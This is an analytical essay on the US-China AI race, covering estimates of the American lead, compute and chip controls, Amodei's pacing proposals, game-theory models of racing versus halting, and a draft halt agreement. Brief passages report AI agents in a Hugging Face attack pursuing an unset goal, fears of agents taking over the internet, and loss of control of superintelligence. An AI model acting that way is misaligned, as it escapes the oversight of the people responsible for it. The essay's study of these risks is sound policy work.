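The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the overall American lead at about six and a half months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Trump gave the longest figure. He may have had classified intelligence, but he cited no source, and he was explaining why the United States would not slow down.

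| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open-weight and best public closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Institute for Progress, reported by Heffernan | October 2026 | American and Chinese models, general ability | About 6.5 months |
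| Amodei | November 2026 | American companies and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Trump | September 2026 | Not stated | At least a year |

### Why the figures disagree

The size of a measured lead depends on the test and the unit. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to compare models from every period on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era. Once most models score near the top of an old test, a real gap between them seems to disappear. Heffernan cites a Stanford figure of 2.7% for the gap in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. On Arena's chess-style scale, that means people would choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is nearly even, but ordinary users' preferences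 are weak evidence of which model is better at AI research.

Analysts can also compare computing power, which is harder to hide than a model. The American advantage looks far larger by this measure, though its size depends on what they count.

- **Chip production.** Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*.
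- **Chips by location.** About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, as Bogaart and colleagues report. That is a ratio of about seven.
- **Individual sites.** Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

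The first measure leaves out the foreign chips China buys, and the second leaves out the chips its companies rent abroad.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which by itself would imply a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a seven-fold advantage implies a lead of about nine months and a 25-fold advantage about fifteen. The observed lead is six and a half months, and the Institute attributes the difference to Chinese developers' distillation of American models.

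Companies' unreleased models make the public figures even less reliable. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Comparisons of public models during that time missed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, uses data OpenAI published in November to point out that the company has an internal model further ahead of its latest release. The American lead is therefore probably longer than a comparison of released models suggests. A secret Chinese model would shorten it, and only an intelligence service would have much chance of finding one.

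Theft could wipe out the lead in models in a day. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, so a country with a tenth of the computing power could not use it on the same scale. Distillation reduces the lead more slowly, and stopping it means restricting customers' access to the best models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has been accused of using both distillation attacks and restricted American chips. The Chinese embassy has called the accusations entirely unfounded.

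### What a month is worth when research speeds up

A six-month lead means more now than it did in 2024, because developers make more progress in six months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for an assessment published in November 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate covers only one American company and does not show how fast Chinese research is moving.

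Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese companies and have been working at double their old speed. In those six months, they made what used to be a year's progress. A Chinese company working at the old speed would need a year to reach the Americans' current level, but one that had also doubled its speed would need only six months. Diplomats and human safety researchers don't automatically work faster when AI does, so each month of delay may give them less time relative to the pace of change in AI.

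A leader that pauses makes no progress, so how long its lead lasts depends on the rival's speed. In the example below, the leader starts six months ahead, meaning the rival would need six months at its present speed to reach the leader's current level. The leader then pauses for three months.

| What happens during the pause | Rival's progress, in months at its present speed | Position at the end |
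|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps its present speed | 3 | Leader 3 months ahead |
| Rival works 1.5 times as fast | 4.5 | Leader 1 month ahead at the rival's new speed |
| Rival works twice as fast | 6 | Level |
| Weights leak after one month | Draws level at once, then gains 2 more | Leader 2 months behind |
| Both countries pause | 0 | Leader 6 months ahead |

If the leader pauses and nothing leaks, its lead lasts L/s months, where L is the starting lead in months and s is the rival's speed as a multiple of its earlier speed. A six-month lead therefore lasts three months against a rival that doubles its speed. The leader should not plan to pause for that whole time, because restarting takes time and the estimate of L could be wrong. If Raschka's estimate of three months is right, a three-month pause would use up the whole lead even if the rival did not speed up. If Trump's estimate is right,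 the leader would still be nine months ahead of that rival.

The leak example assumes that the thief can continue from the stolen model at its usual speed. A chip shortage might slow the thief down, but the pause would still lose its protection after the first month. So good security extends a safe pause more than a slightly longer lead does, if the leader has that security in place before pausing.

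### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants the leading companies to slow down without stopping completely, and to use part of the American lead to work on safety. He gives two reasons. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had set. He worries that in six to twelve months similar agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

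He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, companies would first give independent evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

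The second step depends on the lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, "to give us the breathing room we need". He hopes to gain a year or two, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Most of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China, which he considers the hardest part of the plan.

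Lifland thinks the shortfall is larger. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The two disagree mainly about alignment. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices, while Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

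Qian has a different objection. On a visit to Washington, she asked people who wanted a longer lead before slowing down how long it should be. Nobody had a clear answer, and in practice they seemed to want it as long as possible. She argues that Americans keep feeling threatened because they treat China's plans and resources as if they were achievements in frontier AI. If she is right, a longer lead might never produce a slowdown. A government could guard against this by stating in advance how long a lead it needs and how it will measure it.

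### How much delay the proposals would buy

On 30 November Anthropic voluntarily put part of the plan into practice. Amodei (2026) describes the steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also sets out principles for a law on frontier AI. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

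The AI Futures Project modelled these measures and found that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because only one training run waits while other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because the delay could hurt Anthropic's position against OpenAI but make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous system.

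The waiting periods have more effect because they would apply to every new AI model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which is 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays add up over several generations of AI, but during each wait researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

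All these numbers come from one group's model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. They still suggest that the current proposals would provide months at most, well short of Amodei's year or two. The proposals would also use up little of the lead, so fear of China is a weaker reason to reject them than to reject a full pause.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company had already told investors in October that it had put off a training run for more than a month to protect its weights better. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. This matters for any plan to stop first and negotiate afterwards, because a pause can show China that the United States is serious only if China can see that the pause is real.

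The proposal won support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival companies, but Trump rejected it the day after Amodei published the first essay. According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called that essay a Cold War manual and accused Amodei of trying to contain Chinese AI and preserve American dominance through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes a similar phrase to Xi, but Exame's attribution to the newspaper is safer. State media often reflect official thinking, though a Global Times article is not a formal government reply. Later that month, Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue with Washington, so it had not ruled out talking about the risks.

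### Do chip controls keep the lead, and do they help a halt?

Global Times objected specifically to Amodei's call for tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for stronger action against model theft and distillation.

The controls seem to hold back China's computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's chips to improve greatly by 2030, but think export controls will probably keep it from catching up with Nvidia. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate that only 26% of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. There are early signs that the controls affect models too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases since the United States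 made it harder to rent chips in other Asian countries. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months if measures against distillation also work.

A 16-fold advantage in compute gave the United States a lead of only six and a half months, which is evidence against relying on chip controls. If distillation always halves the lead and each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, the United States would need a 256-fold advantage to reach a 13-month lead through chips alone. Preventing distillation would also produce a 13-month lead, without any change in chip supplies. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that further chip controls would add little while American models remain easy to copy.

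China also has ways around the controls. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress forecast that China's total AI computing power will nearly double by the end of 2027, to the equivalent of 8.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with Chinese companies renting almost a third of it from foreign data centres. Huawei has brought forward a new training chip by nine months, to early 2027. Heffernan says Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and that China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity. He expects energy to decide the contest. That is a market commentator's opinion, but China did add more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025.

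The controls could both help and hinder a halt. If they lengthen the American lead, the United States would have more time to stop first and negotiate. It could also offer to loosen them, which Xi asked for in September, and American-designed chips would still supply about 65% of China's AI computing power in 2027. But the controls also strengthen Chinese suspicion that the United States talks about safety in order to stay ahead. Amodei would seek coordination with China while keeping the controls in place, which rules out the concession Beijing seems to want most. Lifland would pause and negotiate first, and look for further ways to slow China only if the talks failed.

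US export controls on chips will probably lose bargaining value as China's own chips improve, so a US government that wants an agreement has reason to offer to relax them soon. But because chips would be hard to recover once China had them, Washington would probably insist on verifiable limits before allowing the sales.

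## Deciding whether to race or to halt

A government with a lead has time to stop, but it still has to want to. Its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and on how it compares victory, defeat and a catastrophe that would hit both sides. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show which beliefs would make halting serve a state's own interest, though it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

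### Two kinds of dilemma

Many supporters of a race think the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the rival does. The first table shows one state's initial payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, and the rival's are the same.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State halts | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

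Both states therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both halted. A promise to halt does little to change this, because each side gains by breaking it.

The second table shows a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, with payoffs from Katzke and Futerman.

| Trust dilemma | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State halts | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

A state still does better to race if its rival races, but if its rival halts, it now gets 10 by halting too and only 2 by racing. Both halting and both racing are stable outcomes, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Both states are better off if both halt, and only doubt about whether the other will halt keeps them from doing so.

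Which table fits AI depends mostly on how a state would fare if it raced alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, calculates this from the value of victory (V), the damage from losing control of superintelligence (D), and the chance that the winner loses control (p). A mutual halt is worth zero because nothing changes. Racing alone is worth (1 − p)V − pD, which is worse than a mutual halt once p exceeds V/(V + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

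*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building superintelligence and using it may be the same act. A state that has halted could not retaliate against a rival that cheated. The post correctly argues that the crossover, the risk above which halting is better if the rival also halts, does not depend on how bad defeat is. But how bad defeat is does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will halt. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, defeat is as bad as victory is good, and the chance of losing control is 20%. The state should halt if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If defeat is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% confident.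 If the chance of losing control is only 10%, which is the crossover in this example, it would have to be certain.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

An early model of AI races gives a reason for caution about using information about rivals to reduce mistrust. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set randomly between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

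A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Its payoff is 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If every team can see the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, but a close second could overtake it by taking more risks. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety level until the second team would rather lose than take the risk needed to win. That happens when the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by the level of enmity between the teams. With a gap of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6.

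A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak and is more careful if it is strong. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has the same chance of winning as everyone else and has no particular rival to fear. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
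|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Increasing the number of teams from two to five does more harm than giving them any amount of information. But when enmity between teams is low and risk-taking matters much more than skill, teams that know everything about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves.

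Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody will finish the race, so they don't consider a halt. In their model, the danger comes from knowing how close a rival is to superintelligence, but a state deciding whether to keep to a halt needs to know whether its rival is building it at all. Inspectors may find it hard to report whether a state is building without revealing how close it is. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help if it shows whether either side is building, but could hurt if it shows how close they are.

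### The Manhattan Trap and the best reply

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence make racing self-defeating. They work from these assumptions and don't try to settle how dangerous superintelligence is. One assumption is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

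On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at such a scale. Or China might believe it could win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Better security would give China more reason to attack, because it could no longer steal the work.

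The next danger is that the state loses control of its superintelligence. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower the state that made it, and very rapid progress makes this more likely. Finally, the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

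Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, but the inference is weaker than it looks. The three dangers make a mutual race bad for both sides, which is equally true in a prisoner's dilemma. They need to show that racing alone is worse for a state than a mutual halt. The danger of war supports this, because a rival that has halted could still attack. The danger of losing control supports it less, because a state racing alone has nobody forcing it to hurry. The payoff of 2 for racing alone in their table is an assumption. Their best support for it is the premise that states mainly want security, since a state with that aim gains little from defeating a rival that has already stopped.

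The best reply, which starts from the same premise, is that a halt keeps a state secure only until somebody restarts, whereas a victory might keep it secure for good. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it counts either outcome as total defeat. They accept that a government concerned only with its survival would build. That government would halt only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build.

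With the numbers in their payoff table, by contrast, a state should halt if it is just over 11% confident that its rival will halt too. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation follows from the table but not from the example. However, the example leaves out war and domestic tyranny. If these raised the total risk of building superintelligence to 25%, the required confidence would fall to 75%.

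Katzke and Futerman refute the claim that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage must want to race, but they don't show that such a person should halt. If cheating is hard to detect and a few months' head start would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, even a government frightened of superintelligence could reasonably keep racing.

### A model with four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose to race or to pause, with a result that depends on four quantities. It uses formulas instead of fixed payoffs, so a reader can see how much each belief matters.

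- **Capability gap (Δ).** This measures how far the leader is ahead, in computing power, research and wealth. Zero means the two are level.
- **Winner's advantage (W).** A safe victory is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C).** Both states pay this if the winner loses control. At C = 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good.
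- **Technological uncertainty (σ).** The higher this is, the less a lead or a burst of speed determines who wins.

The paper sets the risk of catastrophe at zero for a winner that paused and at 15% for one that raced. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction.

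Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the first, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the second, it pauses even if its rival races. Comparing the thresholds of both states gives four "worlds":

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they don't |
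| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing isn't worth the risk |

In the appendix, the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. If Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the thresholds are:

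- Pause if the rival pauses: C > W(1 − e^(−B))Q/0.15 − 1
- Pause even if the rival races: C > 0.85W(e^B − 1)Q/0.15 − 1

### The cost that turns racing into halting

For two evenly matched states, with a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), B is 1.5. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, for a payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, and each victory is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, so its payoff is about 0.695 − 0.123C. This equals the 0.5 from a joint pause when C is about 1.59. If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C, which equals the 0.182 − 0.123C a state gets by pausing alone when C is about 8.86.

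| State's payoff | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.08 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, the second is a trust dilemma, and in the third pausing is best whatever the rival does. A government that thinks losing control would mean extinction might easily put C above 1.59. But if C is just above that threshold, the government should pause only if it is very confident that its rival will pause too. It would need to be at least 79% sure at C = 2, and at least 31% sure at C = 4.

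Suppose one state leads by Δ = 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Both states race if C is below 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. At C = 2, level states could agree to stop, but a laggard this far behind would refuse. It expects to lose a careful race and get nothing, so it has little to lose by racing. As the gap widens, the laggard's threshold rises towards 4.18.

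This result depends on an odd feature of the formulas, which is that even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins. The "pause" is really a careful race that the laggard is almost certain to lose. Under a real halt, nobody wins while it lasts. Suppose that a halt is worth 0.5 to each state, and that a state racing alone would be sure to finish. Racing alone would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and a state would prefer the halt once C exceeded 2.33, whether it had been ahead or behind. If the halt were worth 0.8, a state would prefer it at any C above 0.33. How well a country expects to live under a halt can therefore matter as much as how much it fears a catastrophe.

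The treatment of uncertainty has a similar problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them must build it. Raising σ only makes speed less useful. For evenly matched states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold from 1.59 to 0.76 and the second from 8.86 to 2.16. Reducing W to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91. If racing carried a 5% risk rather than 15%, the first threshold would rise to 2.93, even though racing would also bring a smaller gain in speed.

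### When the race takes time

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), fits both dilemmas into one simpler model. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

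The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the threshold is c = 2. If both countries are careful, each gets 6. A country that accelerates alone gets 8 − c, so it gains by doing so at c = 1 and loses at c = 3. If its rival accelerates, a country always does better to follow, because a second racer adds no further danger in this model, and the model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony.

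Abraham and colleagues then let the game run for many rounds. General intelligence may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both can keep developing carefully if that earns them enough more per round than accelerating alone would. With the numbers above and c = 1, the advantage has to be at least 0.11 per round if general intelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 1 if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore harder when countries believe general intelligence is near. Once c exceeds 2, the effect reverses, and believing it is near gives them another reason to be careful.

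The condition may be hard to meet, because developers with the best models probably earn more now by moving faster. Countries can also threaten to accelerate if the other side cheats, but the threat is useless if the cheating side finishes first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Root, another RAND author, likewise finds that dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

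### How a national project would change the choice

A national project would probably widen the capability gap at first, by pooling chips and researchers. In the four-world model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If China then stole the model weights, both would be back near parity, where Preemption and Trust are the main possibilities.

The project would also make the winner's advantage (W) look larger. A government that openly seeks a decisive advantage tells its rival that defeat will be total. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits and leave other governments alone would lower W only if China believed it. Heavy public spending would also suggest that American officials were confident of reaching superintelligence, which could make China more confident that a fast enough sprint would win.

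If these effects raised W from 0.7 to 1 and cut σ from 0.2 to 0.1, the first threshold for level states would rise from 0.23 to 1.59. Before the project began, a government that put C at 1 would have been willing to pause alongside a trusted rival, but afterwards it would race regardless.

The effect on C is less certain. A project does not change how bad a catastrophe would be, though haste could push the chance of one above 15%. It could also change what officials believe about the risk. Officials who see frightening test results might become more worried than the public, but a director whose career depends on the project has reasons to play those results down. Unless it produces evidence of this kind, a national project will probably make an agreed halt harder to reach.

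### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but a halt between the United States and China would also have to cover companies and other states with enough chips to continue. Armstrong and colleagues show how much more dangerous a race can become when there are more competitors.

They also treat each state as one person with one set of interests. An American president has to win elections, and a policy that would benefit the country in twenty years may lose votes at the next election. The people who decide may also have private reasons to race. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a leader might hope superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a harm to the nation, but the person who expects to hold that power could see it as a benefit.

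These games mostly leave out cheating, since each state chooses to race or to pause and then does so. A real government could sign an agreement and keep a small secret project as insurance. Its rival's confidence in the agreement depends on verification.

Governments can also disagree about the danger or misjudge each other. If two level states again have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but Washington puts C at 1 and Beijing puts it at 3, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer a mutual pause, but because its C is below 8.86, it races too. A halt therefore depends on persuading the less worried government. Both governments can also end up racing if each is worried but thinks the other is not.

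Real governments have options besides racing and halting. They could slow down without stopping, as Amodei proposes, or follow Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of preparing to survive whatever happens, without trying to win or to restrict progress.

### How people choose in strategy exercises

In strategy exercises, people play the part of these imaginary states. In Intelligence Rising, small teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent while AI advances towards a level that would transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

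Races were common in the games and tended to split players into national blocs. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader, and Katzke and Futerman cite this as support for their warning about war. In a large minority of games, states took over AI companies or partnered with them, which led to direct competition between governments. Players often began negotiating near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states.

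Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitators could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial AI research capacity chose to cheat. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strong verification. The facilitators also came to think it critical to guarantee each government's autonomy, whether or not it was democratic. In the four-world model, such a guarantee lowers W.

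These games are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would. The three facilitators designed the game and co-wrote the paper, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Most players knew a good deal about AI, and many came from groups concerned about its risks. The game also rewards winning and ends at a certain point, so players have less reason to keep a promise than governments do, since governments must live with the result. But people who worry about AI risk should be unusually willing to cooperate, and they still found it hard.

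A RAND exercise explored more directly how Americans might respond to a Chinese national project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which participants advised the president. They first learned that China had launched a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed to have reached it and asked for government support.

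The participants split much as one would expect from the models. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Opinions also depended on whether participants thought the first country to finish would keep its advantage, and on how much time they thought was left to act. Because China was already racing when the exercise began, Predd and colleagues could not observe whether Americans would start a race themselves.

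### How costly do leaders and the public think a catastrophe would be?

Because so much depends on C, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* looks for signs that people now take loss of control more seriously. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute.

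Other surveys have had similar results. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity.

None of these polls measures C. Respondents may want slower progress because they worry about jobs or privacy, and someone who wants superintelligence proved safe first may still not want the United States to stop alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to the statement, warning that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

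The heads of AI companies have also acknowledged the danger. Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of doom at 10% or more, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis has said it is probably not negligible. Under the blog post's formula, a 10% chance of catastrophe makes a mutual halt the better choice if catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as victory is good. Anyone who takes extinction seriously might well think it is. But company heads cannot commit their governments, and they might value victory very highly.

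*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* draws its evidence about governments from President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the national AI safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but none called for a country to give up a lead, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's own order of June 2026 and the dialogue with Beijing suggest that his administration has become more worried since then, but he has still refused to slow American development. Xi speaks more often of keeping AI under human control, but he hasn't said what China would give up for it.

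## Checking what a halt needs against each pathway

Two governments that both wanted to stop racing would still have to agree on what to stop, and each would need to know that the other had done it. A working halt has at least eight requirements:

1. a definition of the banned activity
2. knowledge of where the AI chips are
3. monitoring of what those chips do
4. secure storage of model weights
5. limits on research that would make dangerous AI easier to build
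6. inspection of suspicious sites
7. agreed responses to violations
8. the participation of at least the United States and China

Scher and colleagues cover most of this list in the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The draft is specific enough to show where a halt might fail, but they call their figures best guesses that need further study. They also admit that governments lack the political will for a halt.

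### What the draft agreement would do

The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the basic calculations that chips perform. It sets four rules, in which 10²⁴ means a 1 followed by 24 zeros:

- Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
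- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the threshold slightly below what developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by that date. People could keep using them but could not retrain them extensively.

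States would also have 120 days to gather their AI chips into declared, monitored sites. The rule would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned training run on unmonitored chips would be slow but possible. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. States would update their registers every 90 days, and factories could make AI chips only if inspectors could track the chips.

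The research limits cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training over many small sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical.

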